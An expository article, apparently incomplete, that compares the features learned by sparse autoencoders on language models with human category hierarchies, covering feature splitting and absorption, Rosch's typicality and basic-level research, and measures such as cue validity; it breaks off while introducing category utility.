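# Human category levels and the features of sparse autoencoders: taxonomy, the basic level, typicality and feature splitting

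## What is a sparse autoencoder, and how could its features form a taxonomy?

People sort things into nested categories. A corgi is a dog, a dog is a mammal, and a mammal is an animal. Psychologists study how people use such taxonomies, including which level they choose when naming a thing and why some members of a category seem to them better examples than others. Researchers use sparse autoencoders to study what happens inside artificial neural networks. Sparse autoencoders are small networks trained on the internal states of a larger one, usually a language model, to break those states into parts that a person can name. Some parts respond to broad topics and others to narrow ones, and researchers describe them in taxonomic terms, as parents, children and families. How well these terms fit depends on what the parts are and how researchers decide that one belongs under another.

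### From neurons to features

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Each layer of the model computes a list of numbers, called activations, for every token. Each list corresponds to an arrow in a space with one axis for each number. In some layers each axis belongs to a neuron, a unit that adds up its inputs and passes on a single number. An obvious way to find out what a network represents is to note what makes each neuron respond.

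That has limited success because many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several apparently unrelated things. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) cite a neuron in an image network that responds to cat faces and the fronts of cars. In the small language model they studied, one neuron responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text.

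The usual explanation for polysemantic neurons is superposition. A layer with 512 neurons has room for only 512 directions at right angles to one another, but a network may have use for many more properties than that, and it can represent them if the directions overlap a little. Each direction then picks up some interference from its neighbours, which does little harm as long as few properties are present in the same input. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* that a network can also have polysemantic neurons when its directions are at right angles, if those directions do not line up with the neurons' axes. And people rely on their own categories when they judge that a neuron's inputs have "no evident connection". Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*, discuss Nick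 Cammarata's argument that the cat-and-car neuron detects a single shape that cat faces and car fronts have in common.

### Inside a sparse autoencoder

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) gives up on neurons as the units of description and learns new ones. It takes in an activation list x, converts it into a list f that is usually much longer and almost entirely zeros, and rebuilds x from f. The entries of f are the SAE's features, which many papers call latents. The encoding step is

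f = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc)

The matrix W_enc has one row for each feature. Multiplying a feature's row by x gives a score for how well the input matches that feature. The offset b_enc raises or lowers the score, and ReLU replaces any negative result with zero. If a feature scores 3.2 on some token and its offset is −2, it fires with an activation of 1.2. If it scores 1.5, the result is −0.5, so its activation is zero.

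The decoding step is

x̂ = W_dec f + b_dec

Each feature has a column in the decoder matrix, a vector in activation space called its decoder direction. The reconstruction x̂ is the sum of the active features' decoder directions, each multiplied by that feature's activation, plus a constant offset. A feature can therefore be described by the inputs on which it fires or by its decoder direction, and the two descriptions need not match.

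Training adjusts the matrices and offsets to make the following quantity small, on average, over a very large number of tokens:

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ

The squared error penalizes an inaccurate copy, and the sum of activations penalizes using features at all. λ sets the strength of the second penalty, so a higher λ gives a sparser code and a worse copy. With the loss as written, an SAE could lower this penalty without making its code sparser, by shrinking all its activations and lengthening its decoder columns to compensate. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) prevents this by multiplying each activation in the penalty by the length of that feature's decoder column.

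The penalty also shrinks the activations of features that should fire, which makes the copy less accurate. The TopK variant avoids this because it needs no penalty on activations. It computes the same kind of scores, keeps the k largest, and sets the rest to zero. Whether a feature fires in a ReLU SAE depends only on its own score, whereas in a TopK SAE a feature with a positive score stays at zero if k other features score higher. Two other variants are common. BatchTopK applies the limit across a batch of inputs, so some inputs can have more active features than others, and JumpReLU learns a separate threshold for each feature.

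An SAE's dictionary size is the number of features it has, and its L0 is the average number active on an input, so a lower L0 means a sparser code. Bricken and colleagues trained dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 features on a layer of 512 neurons. Templeton and colleagues trained dictionaries of up to about 34 million features on Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial language model from Anthropic, with fewer than 300 active on a typical token. Dictionary size and L0 can vary quite independently. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) trained eight SAEs on GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI language model. The largest had 128 times as many features as the smallest (98,304 against 768), but L0 rose only from about 35 to about 44.

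Neither version of the training uses categories, and standard training imposes no hierarchy on the features (Cao, Nhat and colleagues, 2026, *Tree SAE*). Any hierarchy must come from the data, the network under study, or the pressure to rebuild activations with few features.

### What a feature stands for

A feature here means a unit that an SAE has learned. It is at best an estimate of an underlying property, something the studied network itself represents. Shi and colleagues stress that the underlying properties of a trained network are usually unknown, and that an SAE can score well on the standard tests while dividing one underlying property among several features. Psychologists work with attributes, the properties that people list for objects, such as "has feathers" or "barks". A feature labelled "dog" might capture all or part of an underlying property, and neither the feature nor the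 underlying property has to match the attributes people would list for dogs.

The label comes from a separate procedure. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026) describe the basic version in *Position*. Researchers show a language model some texts that strongly activate the feature alongside texts that do not, and ask it what the first group has in common. To check the answer, they have a model mark whether other texts contain the proposed concept, then compare the marks with the feature's activations.

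To claim that a feature corresponds to a category, a researcher needs evidence of both specificity, meaning that the concept is present when the feature fires, and sensitivity, meaning that the feature fires whenever the concept is present. Templeton and colleagues measured specificity and found that strong activations fitted the labels well for the four features they examined most closely. They had more difficulty measuring sensitivity. A researcher can therefore have good evidence that a "dog" feature fires only on dogs but very little evidence that it fires on all of them.

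### Three ways to read a hierarchy

A taxonomy organizes categories by class inclusion. Every corgi is a dog, but not every dog is a corgi, so the set of corgis lies inside the larger set of dogs. Class inclusion is transitive, so if all dogs are animals, all corgis are too. It is also stricter than association, since leashes go with dogs and paws are parts of them, but neither is a kind of dog.

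The closest analogue in an SAE is nesting of inputs within one dictionary. A general (parent) feature should fire on everything that makes a specific (child) feature fire, and on other things besides. Cao and colleagues write the test, which earlier work used in various forms, as a fraction:

coverage = (inputs on which parent and child both fire) ÷ (inputs on which the child fires)

If coverage exceeds a threshold, the pair counts as parent and child. This test can give wrong results. One feature fired on about 20% of all tokens and had no apparent meaning, yet it counted as the parent of most of the interpretable features because it was nearly always active when they were. Another feature fired mainly on words about time, such as "today" and "morning". The test counted a feature that fired on "Republican" and "Democrat" as its child, with perfect coverage, because the time feature was also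 very weakly active on those words.

Decoder directions give a second reading, which catches errors of that kind. Researchers measure the angle between two directions by its cosine, which is 1 when they coincide and 0 when they are at right angles. Templeton and colleagues found that the distance between directions roughly tracks how related the features are in meaning. Features for Alcatraz and the Presidio lie near their Golden Gate Bridge feature, and features for Lake Tahoe and Yosemite lie farther away. But closeness shows only that features are associated, not that one is a kind of the other, since Alcatraz is not a kind of bridge. The cosine is also the same whichever feature is taken first, so it cannot show which of the two is more general.

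Researchers who use directions to find hierarchies therefore add a further check. *HiPACE* (2026) takes its families from WordNet, a database that arranges English words from general to specific, and compares the decoder directions of real families (such as fruit with apple, banana and pear) with those of families whose siblings are random. Cao and colleagues combine directions with coverage. They train a simple classifier to pick out the tokens on which the child feature fires, treat its weights as the true direction of the child's concept, and require the decoder directions of both parent and child to point that way. The pair with the time feature as parent and the political feature as child failed this test.

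On a third reading, the taxonomy links features in a small dictionary to related features in a larger one trained on the same network. Templeton and colleagues found one "San Francisco" feature in a dictionary of one million features, two in a dictionary of four million and eleven in a dictionary of 34 million, which is an example of feature splitting. Leask and colleagues matched features across dictionaries by the cosine similarity of their decoder directions, with a cut-off of 0.7 for GPT-2. Bricken and colleagues matched them by how similarly they activate. With either method, the links don't form a clean tree, because some features in the large dictionary match several in the small one and others match none.

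### A corgi, a poodle and a cat

These readings can differ with only three inputs, the words "corgi", "poodle" and "cat". Suppose a toy network has a direction for dogs in general and a perpendicular direction for what distinguishes corgis from other dogs. A small dictionary has one feature that fires on corgi and poodle and another that fires on cat. A larger dictionary has four features, "cat", "noun", "corgi" and "dog". "Cat" fires on cat. "Noun" fires on all three words, and its direction is perpendicular to all the others. "Corgi" fires on corgi, and its direction lies halfway between the general dog direction and the corgi direction because it carries both. "Dog" writes the general dog direction but fires only on poodle. It doesn't fire on corgi because of feature absorption, in which a general feature fails to fire where a specific one already carries its content. The small dictionary's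 dog feature points midway between the larger dictionary's "dog" and "corgi".

| Pair in the large dictionary | Nested inputs (coverage) | Decoder directions (cosine) | Descent from the small dictionary |
|---|---|---|---|
| "dog" and "corgi" | 0 | 0.71 | both match the feature for the two breeds |
| "noun" and "corgi" | 1 | 0 | "noun" matches nothing |

Nesting puts corgi under noun and doesn't link it to dog. Directions relate corgi to dog without placing either above the other. Descent comes closest to the human taxonomy because it puts corgi under a feature that covers both breeds. But that feature belongs to the small dictionary, and the "dog" feature in the large dictionary is corgi's sibling.

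Features in trained dictionaries also often fail to nest where the labels nest exactly. Zhang and colleagues tested 36 SAEs on Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google, using words grouped by their opening letters, so that every word in the "st" group is also in the "s" group. For each group, they took the narrowest feature that fired on at least 70% of the words. Only 0.8% of 58,104 nested pairs of groups yielded nested features. In 39% of the pairs, the same feature was selected for both groups, and in 29%, neither feature's inputs lay inside the other's. Spelling groups are very different from categories like corgis, and strict nesting is a demanding standard for noisy units. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that features will nest whenever categories do.

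### What there is to compare

We can compare features with human categories by their levels, members and gradients. People prefer to name things at a middle level, such as "dog", rather than at a more general or specific one, so we can ask whether features fall at these three levels and favour the middle one. We can also ask whether a "dog" feature activates on the things people call dogs, including corgis. Finally, people judge some dogs to be better examples than others, and a feature's activation also varies in degree, so we can ask whether the two orderings match.

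Anyone who labels a feature "dog" and uses it to find or suppress mentions of dogs assumes that the feature matches the category, and will miss corgis if the feature does not fire on them. General words may be riskier labels. In an experiment by Zhang and colleagues on artificial data, naming learned units after the best-matching category gave the wrong name for at least 80% of parent categories but fewer than 5% of child categories.

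## How do people organise categories, and why are some members more typical than others?

People who know that a canary is a bird and that birds are animals can infer that canaries breathe. In 1969 Allan Collins and Ross Quillian proposed that memory holds such knowledge as a branching network, in which "canary" links to "bird" and "bird" links to "animal". Each attribute appears only once, at the highest level where it generally holds, so "is yellow" goes with canary, "has wings" with bird and "breathes" with animal. This leaves people much less to learn, because someone who finds out that a Scottish terrier is a dog does not have to learn separately that it breathes and has a liver. Exceptions go lower down, so "flies" can stay with bird as long as "cannot fly" goes with penguin.

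### Timing the tree

If memory stores each attribute only once, people should take longer to retrieve some attributes than others. To confirm that a canary breathes, a person would have to pass from canary to bird, then to animal. Collins and Quillian therefore timed people as they judged short sentences true or false. People took longer to confirm "a canary is a bird" than "a canary is a canary", and longer still to confirm "a canary is an animal". Sentences about attributes showed the same pattern.

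This distance effect made the network famous, but later researchers often failed to find it, as Murphy, Hampton and Milovanovic note in *Semantic Memory Redux*. Sometimes the order reverses. People confirm "a horse is an animal" faster than "a horse is a mammal", although animal is the more distant category. Langston gives this example in *Cognitive Psychology, Notes 8*, and Rips, Shoben and Smith had reported reversals of this kind in 1973. A defender of the network could reply that most people rarely think of mammals as a level between horses and animals, so only the arrangement of categories in the network needs to change.

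Redrawing the category tree does not explain typicality. "A robin is a bird" and "a penguin is a bird" each cross one link, yet people confirm the sentence about robins faster. Smith, Shoben and Rips (1974) explained this with the feature comparison model, which has no links between categories. Its "features" are attributes in the sense used here. In this model, a person first compares everything they know about the two words. If the overlap is very large or very small, they answer at once. Otherwise, they check only the attributes that define the category. Robins overlap so much with the general idea of a bird that the first step is enough, while penguins need both. The model can also allow for reversals, because a penguin might have more in common with a typical animal than with a typical bird. Its weak point is the second step, since most researchers no longer think that everyday categories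 have defining attributes.

Experiments with familiar words can't easily show whether people reason through a stored hierarchy, because people may have memorized some facts directly, such as that whales are mammals. Murphy and colleagues therefore taught people new hierarchies. They used coloured shapes whose attributes nested (every brown shape was large, for instance), then artificial bugs in nested categories, then a tree of invented categories. None of these produced the response times that the network predicts. The distance effect appeared only in a fourth experiment, in which people memorized pairs of category names. The team concluded that people can store a hierarchy and reason their way up it, but find this difficult and avoid it when they can. They seem to do it when they have no other information. Someone who hears that a friend has bought a "muffelet", an unfamiliar kind of dog,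 will expect it to have four legs and probably to bark.

A person can know that corgis are dogs and dogs are animals without storing those relations as a tree. The hierarchy may be implicit in the attributes the categories share. A sparse autoencoder has no links between its features either, but this alone does not make its features unlike human categories.

### How people rate typicality

The standard measurements of typicality come from Rosch (1975), *Cognitive Representations of Semantic Categories*. She asked students to rate how well each member of a category fitted their "idea or image" of it, from 1 for a very good example to 7 for a very poor one. She explained in the instructions that a retriever is a very "doggy dog" and a Pekinese less so, and that this has nothing to do with which dog a person would rather own. Her results come from 209 students and cover ten categories of 50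 to 60 members each, including fruit, birds, vehicles and furniture.

The average ratings were very stable. When Rosch split the raters into random halves, the two halves' ratings correlated at 0.97 or higher in every category, and the ratings of students from the west and east coasts of the United States correlated at 0.92 or higher. Averages over many people can agree closely even when individuals don't, but individual raters also agreed strongly about the best examples. In nine of the ten categories, 95% of the raters gave the top member a score of 1.

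However, Rosch had chosen categories that were likely to give clear results. Of the 17 categories of concrete nouns that were common enough for her purposes, she dropped seven. She excluded categories whose members are parts of something, such as parts of the body, and categories that cut across many others, such as food. She also excluded "animal" because people often use the word to mean "mammal", which may help explain the result with horses.

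Typicality also affects how people perform tasks other than rating. In later experiments in the same paper, Rosch gave people a category name two seconds before showing them a pair of words or pictures, and asked them to judge whether the two matched. Hearing the name first changed how quickly they answered, by an amount that depended on whether the items were good or poor examples of the category.

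### Family resemblance

Rosch and Mervis (1975) proposed in *Family Resemblances* that the most typical members of a category are those that share the most attributes with the other members. The title comes from the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein, who argued that the things a word applies to need not all have something in common. Each can resemble some of the others in some respects, as members of a family do.

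They took six categories with 20 members each and had 400 students list attributes, with 20 students for each item and 90 seconds for each list. Two judges removed attributes that were clearly false and filled in those that clearly applied to other members as well. Each item then received a score:

family resemblance of an item = Σ n(a), summed over the item's attributes a

Here n(a) is the number of members, out of 20, that have attribute a. An attribute that 15 members share adds 15 to each of their scores, and an attribute that only one member has adds 1 to its score. Items had roughly equal numbers of attributes, so a high score meant that an item's attributes were widely shared, not just that it had many attributes.

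| Category | Correlation between family resemblance and typicality | Attributes shared by the five most typical members | Attributes shared by the five least typical members |
|---|---|---|---|
| Furniture | 0.88 | 13 | 2 |
| Vehicle | 0.92 | 36 | 2 |
| Fruit | 0.85 | 16 | 0 |
| Weapon | 0.94 | 9 | 0 |
| Vegetable | 0.84 | 3 | 0 |
| Clothing | 0.91 | 21 | 0 |

Four categories had only one attribute that belonged to all 20 members, and two had none. Some of those attributes did little to distinguish the category from others ("you eat it" is true of all fruit but also of bread). Yet people who heard about the results insisted that the members must have many attributes in common. Rosch and Mervis suggest that these people were thinking of the best examples, which do share many attributes. Anyone who labels an SAE feature by looking only at the inputs that activate it most strongly could similarly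 overestimate how much all the inputs that activate it have in common.

Narrower categories gave similar results. When students rated and described pictures of cars, trucks, airplanes, chairs, tables and lamps, the correlations between typicality and shared attributes ran from 0.69 for lamps to 0.94 for cars, although members of these categories had many more attributes in common than members of broader ones. Because correlations can't show that shared attributes cause typicality, Rosch and Mervis also taught people artificial categories made of letter strings. Strings that shared more letters with the rest of their category were easier to learn, and people rated them as more typical.

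### Ideals and frequency

Shared attributes only partly explain typicality. Barsalou (1985) compared ordinary categories, such as fruit, with categories that people form around a goal, such as things to eat on a diet. He tested three factors that might determine typicality. Central tendency is a member's average similarity to the other members, which is close to what Rosch and Mervis measured. An ideal is the attribute that would best serve the category's purpose, such as having no calories. Frequency of instantiation is how often people think they encounter something as a member of the category. In ordinary categories, all three helped to predict typicality. In goal-based categories, ideals and frequency predicted it but central tendency did not, so a food with no calories can be a better example of a diet food than one with an average number.

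Frequency of instantiation is different from general familiarity. Everyone knows scissors, but few people encounter them as weapons, and they rank near the bottom of Rosch and Mervis's list of weapons. Barsalou found that general familiarity explained little about typicality once he controlled for frequency of instantiation. Exposure can also change typicality ratings quickly. Novick (2003) found that people rated airplanes as more typical vehicles from a few hours after the September 11, 2001 attacks until about a month later, and that the ratings were back to normal after four and a half months.

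Typicality also depends on point of view. When Barsalou and Sewell (1984) asked American undergraduates to judge typicality as if they were a French person, a business person or a hippie, the ranking of category members changed. Rosch's very high correlations therefore show agreement among people who share a culture and a task, and we shouldn't treat her ratings as a fixed property of the categories. If a network's features don't match those ratings, it might mean only that the network learned from text with a different point of view.

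### Prototypes and exemplars

On a prototype account, people store a summary of each category. The summary for birds might give large weights to having feathers and flying, and smaller ones to singing and being small. To judge a new item, a person adds up the weights of its attributes. A higher total makes the item more typical, and the item counts as a member if the total passes some threshold. An SAE feature scores its inputs in much the same way. The prototype account explains how robins can be more typical birds than penguins, and how a category can exist without an attribute that every member shares. Its main weakness is that the summary doesn't include which attributes tend to occur together, for example that small birds are more likely to sing than large ones.

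On an exemplar account, people store individual instances and compare new items with those. In a common version, each stored instance j contributes a similarity that shrinks with its distance from the new item x:

s(x, j) = exp(−c · d(x, j))

The distance d counts the differences between x and a stored instance, and c sets how fast similarity falls with distance. With c = 1, an identical instance contributes 1, one at distance 1 contributes 0.37 and one at distance 3 contributes 0.05. The probability that a person calls x a bird is its total similarity to stored birds divided by its total similarity to everything stored. A few close matches can outweigh many distant ones, so a person can recognize a penguin by remembering other penguins, however little it resembles the average bird. Robins are typical because they are close to many stored birds. The model also accounts for the effect of frequency,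 since each new encounter adds an instance.

Experiments have supported each account under different conditions. Medin and Schaffer (1978) found that an exemplar model fitted their data better than prototype models, whereas Smith and Minda found that people who learned categories of dot patterns relied more on prototypes. Both accounts predict that people will judge robins more typical birds than penguins, so a feature that activates more strongly for robins could resemble either one.

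### Uncertain boundaries

Both accounts allow for members that are hard to classify. McCloskey and Glucksberg (1978), in *Natural Categories*, had 30 students decide whether each of 540 items belonged to a category, then repeat the task in another session. The students agreed that chairs are furniture and cucumbers are not. On items of middling typicality, such as bookends, they disagreed with one another and often changed their own answers between sessions. The psychologist James Hampton describes such categories as clusters whose centres people agree on but whose boundaries they dispute. More careful thought does not seem to make the boundaries much clearer. Hampton, Dubois and Yeh found that people gave no more all-or-none answers when the task had a technical context than when it had a practical one.

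Typicality differs from degree of membership. The philosophers Stephen Laurence and Eric Margolis point to people who rate robins as better examples of birds than ostriches but also say that a thing either is a bird or isn't. A penguin is an atypical bird but fully a bird, whereas it may be unclear whether bookends are furniture at all. A feature that fires weakly on an input could correspond to either low typicality or doubtful membership.

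### Where nesting fails

Class inclusion is transitive, but Hampton (1982) showed in *A demonstration of intransitivity in natural categories* that people's judgements about categories often aren't. In his first experiment, 10 of 20 students accepted that a car seat is a chair and that a chair is furniture, but denied that a car seat is furniture. In a second experiment, with 22 students and eight general categories, 14 of the 15 who accepted clocks as furniture said that Big Ben was a clock but not furniture. All 17 who agreed that birds are pets said that a vulture is a bird but not a pet.

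Overall, 22% of the relevant cases in the first experiment and 21% in the second were intransitive. Hampton chose the objects to produce this effect and expected it in about a quarter of cases, so these figures don't show how often it occurs naturally. The answers were not careless, since people tended to give intransitive answers for the same objects. When he asked again at the end whether the middle categories belonged to the general ones, people were also no less confident than before.

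Hampton concluded that double meanings could explain the intransitive answers for about half the objects at most. "Lamp", for example, might include car headlights in one sense but only pieces of furniture in another. Students who kept to the furniture sense should then have denied that a headlight is a lamp. Hampton checked the 44 objects on which opinion was most divided. Leaving aside the intransitive answers, students rejected the object from both categories 230 times, as this explanation predicts, but accepted it in both 232 times. His own explanation is that people hear "chairs are furniture" as "chairs are typically furniture". Chairs resemble furniture in having legs and being found in homes. Car seats resemble chairs in having a back and being something to sit on, and those resemblances don't carry over to furniture.

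The coverage test for parent and child features has the same loophole whenever its threshold is below 1. Suppose the threshold is 0.8, a "dog" feature fires on 80% of the inputs that activate a "corgi" feature, and an "animal" feature fires on 80% of those that activate "dog". Both pairs pass the test, yet "animal" might not fire on any corgis if they are all among the dogs it misses. People's exceptions, however, follow a pattern. They occur when an object resembles its immediate category in ways that have little to do with the category above, so random gaps in a feature's coverage would not count as a human-like failure of nesting.

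People also put the same thing in more than one category. Rosch and Mervis's lists include "tomato" under both fruits and vegetables, and "tank" under both vehicles and weapons. When Rosch and Mervis asked another 400 students to name three categories for each item, the typical members belonged most clearly to the expected category, and the atypical ones had stronger ties to other categories. Correlations between typicality and the dominance of the expected category ranged from 0.67 to 0.83.

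People classify food, which Rosch had left out, in more than one useful way. Ross and Murphy (1999) found that people sort foods both by kind, such as breads, meats and fruits, and by occasion, such as breakfast foods and snacks. A bagel is both a bread and a breakfast food. People use kinds to guess what a food contains and occasions to guess when someone would eat it. A tree that allows each item only one parent can't include both classifications.

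### What a human-like hierarchy would look like

If features formed a hierarchy like the human one, we would expect several things of them:

- **Gradients:** A feature for a category should respond more strongly to members that share many attributes with the others, and to members that often appear in that role.
- **Stable centres:** Repeated training runs should agree on robins and chairs, and disagree mostly about borderline cases such as bookends.
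- **Patterned exceptions:** A general feature should miss atypical members of the categories below it more often than typical ones.
- **Several parents:** "Bagel" should fall under both bread and breakfast, and atypical members should have more of these outside ties.
- **A preferred level:** Features should favour the middle level that people usually choose when they name things.

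## What is the basic level, and what explains it?

A person who sees a corgi in the park will usually say "dog", although "animal" and "corgi" would also be correct. In *How Shall a Thing Be Called?* (1958), the psychologist Roger Brown argued that people name a thing at the level that is most useful in most situations. Anthropologists noticed a similar preference in how people ordinarily classify plants and animals. Brent Berlin held that the natural groups in this classification are genera, such as oak and maple, and that plant names at this level are the first to appear in a language.

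Rosch, Mervis and colleagues (1976), in *Basic Objects in Natural Categories*, extended the idea to man-made things and called the preferred level the basic level. They started from the fact that attributes come in clusters. For example, animals with feathers usually have wings, and animals with fur usually don't. The basic level should be the most general level at which category members share a large cluster of attributes. Superordinate categories, such as furniture, lie above it, and subordinate categories, such as kitchen chair, lie below it. They tested this in twelve experiments, most of which used items from nine taxonomies: musical instruments, fruit, tools, clothing, furniture, vehicles, trees, fish and birds.

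### Attributes, movements and shapes

In the first experiment, 200 students listed attributes for 90 category names, with 20 students for each name. The team kept the attributes that at least six of the 20 had listed, and seven judges corrected the results. In the second experiment, students described the muscle movements they make when they use each object. A movement counted as shared only if at least four people mentioned it for the same body part at the same point in the same activity.

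| Taxonomy | Shared attributes (superordinate / basic / subordinate) | Shared movements (superordinate / basic / subordinate) |
|---|---|---|
| Furniture | 0 / 7.0 / 7.8 | 1 / 11.7 / 12.3 |
| Clothing | 2 / 8.3 / 9.7 | 2 / 19.0 / 19.2 |
| Musical instrument | 1 / 8.3 / 8.7 | 0 / 16.7 / 16.2 |
| Vehicle | 1 / 11.7 / 16.8 | 1 / 18.0 / 18.2 |

People sit down on all chairs in much the same way, but there is no one way of using all furniture. Kitchen chairs have very little in common beyond what all chairs share. Vehicles are a partial exception, since their subordinate categories add about five attributes.

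The kind of attribute also changes from level to level. Of the ten attributes that remained at the superordinate level, seven were very general functions, such as "you wear it". The basic level adds many adjectives and nouns, including names of parts such as "legs" and "buttons", while the subordinate level adds almost only adjectives, such as "large" and "soft". Tversky and Hemenway, in *Objects, Parts, and Categories*, explained the basic level mainly in terms of parts.

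People might list attributes that they associate with the word "chair" rather than attributes they would notice in chairs. As a check, two people each described 20 actual examples of nine kinds of thing, including chairs, guitars and birds. Their descriptions included every attribute on the corrected lists.

The next two experiments relied less on words. For the third, the team traced the outlines of 64 pictured objects, four from each of 16 basic categories, and scaled them to the same size. They then laid one outline over another and measured overlap as the area the two shared divided by the area they did not. In 15 of the 16 categories, objects overlapped more with others in their basic category than with other members of their superordinate category. Objects in the same subordinate category usually overlapped even more, but this second increase was much smaller.

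In the fourth experiment, students tried to identify outlines made by averaging two objects. When both objects came from the same basic category, students named the category correctly for an average of 25 of 32 outlines. When the objects came from different basic categories, such as a chair and a table, students could identify the superordinate category only if they could still make out one of the objects. So it seems that chairs are similar enough in shape for their average to be recognizable, but different kinds of furniture are not.

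### Recognition and naming

If people can picture a chair but not furniture in general, hearing "chair" should prepare them to see one and hearing "furniture" should not. In the fifth experiment, students heard a name, saw a card for a fifth of a second through a patchy mask, and had to say which side of the card the object was on. They were right 90% of the time after a basic name, 88% after a subordinate name and 69% after a superordinate name. The superordinate name helped no more than hearing no name.

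The sixth experiment used priming, which tests whether a cue given just before a task speeds people up. Students pressed a key if two pictures were physically identical. A basic name as the cue cut the average response time from 601 to 554 milliseconds, and a subordinate name cut it from 612 to 568. A superordinate name had no reliable effect.

These experiments distinguish the basic level from the levels above it but not from those below. The seventh experiment distinguishes it from both. Students heard a name, saw a picture and judged whether the two matched. They took 535 milliseconds to confirm a basic name, 591 for a superordinate name and 659 for a subordinate one. Subordinate names may have taken longer partly because they were often phrases, such as "cross-cutting handsaw".

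In two experiments, children matched pictures that belonged together. Three-year-olds were right 99% of the time when the matching pictures shared a basic-level category (two cats, shown with a car), but 55% of the time when they shared only a superordinate category (a cat and a dog). Knowing the words doesn't explain this difference, because the three-year-olds sorted basic categories better than they could name them.

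The last three experiments were about language. Students who named pictures used a basic name more than 98% of the time, even when the pack contained two kinds of chair that the word "chair" did not distinguish. They did so although they knew nearly all the other names, and although the superordinate word was more common in written English in nine of 15 comparisons. Sarah, a girl whose early speech Brown had recorded, used almost only basic names for the things in these taxonomies. In American Sign Language, the team found consistent signs for 90% of the basic categories of man-made objects and fruit, but only 33% of the superordinate categories and 8% of the subordinate ones.

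### When people prefer another level

Among the biological categories, bird, fish and tree turned out to be basic, although the team had followed Berlin in expecting sparrow, trout and maple to be. Students listed 14 attributes for birds in general and only two more, on average, for particular kinds such as sparrows. They also named the pictures "bird", "fish" and "tree".

Rosch and colleagues considered two explanations. The first was that genera might not be distinct clusters, since some oaks resemble maples in tree shape, leaf shape and seeds. Berlin replied that people who make folk classifications live in one region and meet only a few varieties of each genus. The second, which the team thought more likely, was that city students don't know the attributes that distinguish an oak from a maple. English has single words for oak and trout but not for kitchen chair, which suggests that English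 speakers once treated oak and trout as basic categories.

The preferred level can differ between tasks as well as between people. Coley, Medin and Atran (1997) asked American students and Itza' Maya in Guatemala how far they would generalize a new fact about a plant or animal. Both the students and the Maya generalized confidently within a genus-level category such as trout, but much less confidently to all fish. So the students relied on the genus when reasoning, even though students like them name things and list attributes at a more general level.

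Expertise also changes the basic level. One of Rosch's participants, a former airplane mechanic, listed many more attributes than the others and pictured planes from below, with their engines, while other people pictured them from the top or side. Tanaka and Taylor (1991), in *Object Categories and Expertise*, studied the effect systematically with 12 dog experts and 12 birdwatchers, all with at least ten years' experience. Each group served as the novices in the other's field. Outside their field, participants listed many more new attributes for "dog" or "bird" than for specific kinds such as "beagle" or "robin". Within their field, they listed almost as many for the specific kinds, used specific names as often as basic ones, and recognized objects equally fast at both levels. For these experts, the specific level roughly matched the basic level but did not replace it.

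Everyone recognizes some objects first at a level more specific than the basic level. Rosch and colleagues predicted that this would happen with very atypical members of a category, such as penguins. Jolicoeur, Gluck and Kosslyn (1984) confirmed the prediction and called the level at which a person first recognizes an object its entry point. The entry point is usually "bird" for a robin and "penguin" for a penguin. D'Lauro, Tanaka and Curran (2008), in *The preferred level of face categorization depends on discriminability*, list faces as another exception and propose that how quickly people identify a face depends on how easily they can tell it from the other faces.

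Very brief viewing favours more general categories, unlike the exceptions so far, which all favour more specific ones. Mack and Palmeri (2015), in *The Dynamics of Categorization*, report that people normally recognize a dog fastest as a dog, but at a glance they recognize it faster as an animal. Rogers and Patterson (2007), in *Object categorization*, found the same reversal when they made healthy people respond quickly. They also found it in patients with semantic dementia, a disease that gradually destroys knowledge of words and things. These patients were more accurate with "animal" than with "dog".

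These reversals are hard to reconcile with what Rosch and colleagues suggested from their response times, that people first recognize a chair and then infer that it is furniture. A patient who can tell that something is an animal, but no longer that it is a dog, can't be inferring "animal" from "dog". Rogers and Patterson propose that people represent an object as a pattern of activity across many units, with similar patterns for similar things. All animals have roughly similar patterns, so an incomplete or damaged pattern can be enough to recognize an animal but not enough to recognize a dog. People can therefore be fastest at the basic level when they have time to respond normally, even if it isn't the first step in recognition.

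### Cue validity

Response times show that people prefer the basic level. Rosch and colleagues explained this preference with cue validity, the probability that an object belongs to a category given that it has some attribute. If 90% of things with wings are birds, wings have a cue validity of 0.9 for "bird". To score a whole category, they added up the cue validities of its attributes, and they claimed that the total is highest at the basic level.

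Gregory Murphy pointed out in 1982 that the basic level can't be the level with the highest total cue validity. Every bird is an animal, so a thing with wings is at least as likely to be an animal as to be a bird. The same holds for every attribute, so the most general category always has the highest total.

Suppose a toy world contains eight equally common objects: a corgi, a poodle, a Siamese cat, a Persian cat, a sedan, a sports car, a city bus and a school bus. There are two superordinate categories (animal and vehicle), four basic categories (dog, cat, car and bus) and eight subordinate categories, each with a single object. Each superordinate category has two attributes that all its members share and nothing else has. Each basic category has five such attributes, and each subordinate category has one. The corgi therefore has eight attributes: two as an animal, five as a dog and one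 as a corgi.

| Score | Animal | Dog | Corgi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cue validity, all attributes | 16 | 8 | 4 |
| Cue validity, only attributes that all members share | 2 | 6 | 4 |
| Collocation | 8 | 7 | 4 |
| Category utility | 1.19 | 1.28 | 0.70 |

Rosch and colleagues had anticipated the problem in a footnote, explaining that they meant only attributes common to the category. In the toy world, this restriction moves the peak to "dog". Real categories are less uniform, though. Some birds can't fly, and Rosch and Mervis had found at most one attribute that all 20 members of a superordinate category shared. Anyone who uses this version has to decide how common an attribute must be before it counts, and that decision may affect which level comes out as basic.

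The reverse probability, that a member of the category has a given attribute, creates the opposite problem because it is generally highest for the most specific categories. A robin, for example, is more likely to fly than a bird in general. Gregory Jones proposed multiplying the two probabilities, which gives the collocation score in the table. This score can peak at the middle level, but it often doesn't in either the toy world or real attribute lists.

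### Category utility

Corter and Gluck (1992), in *Explaining Basic Categories*, asked what categories are for. They argued that a category is useful if knowing that something belongs to it helps a person guess its attributes, and that people come to prefer the categories that help most. They had first put the idea forward in *Information, Uncertainty, and the Utility of Categories* (Gluck and Corter, 1985). The category utility of a category C is

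CU(C) = P(C) × Σ [P(f|C)² − P(f)²], summed over all attributes f

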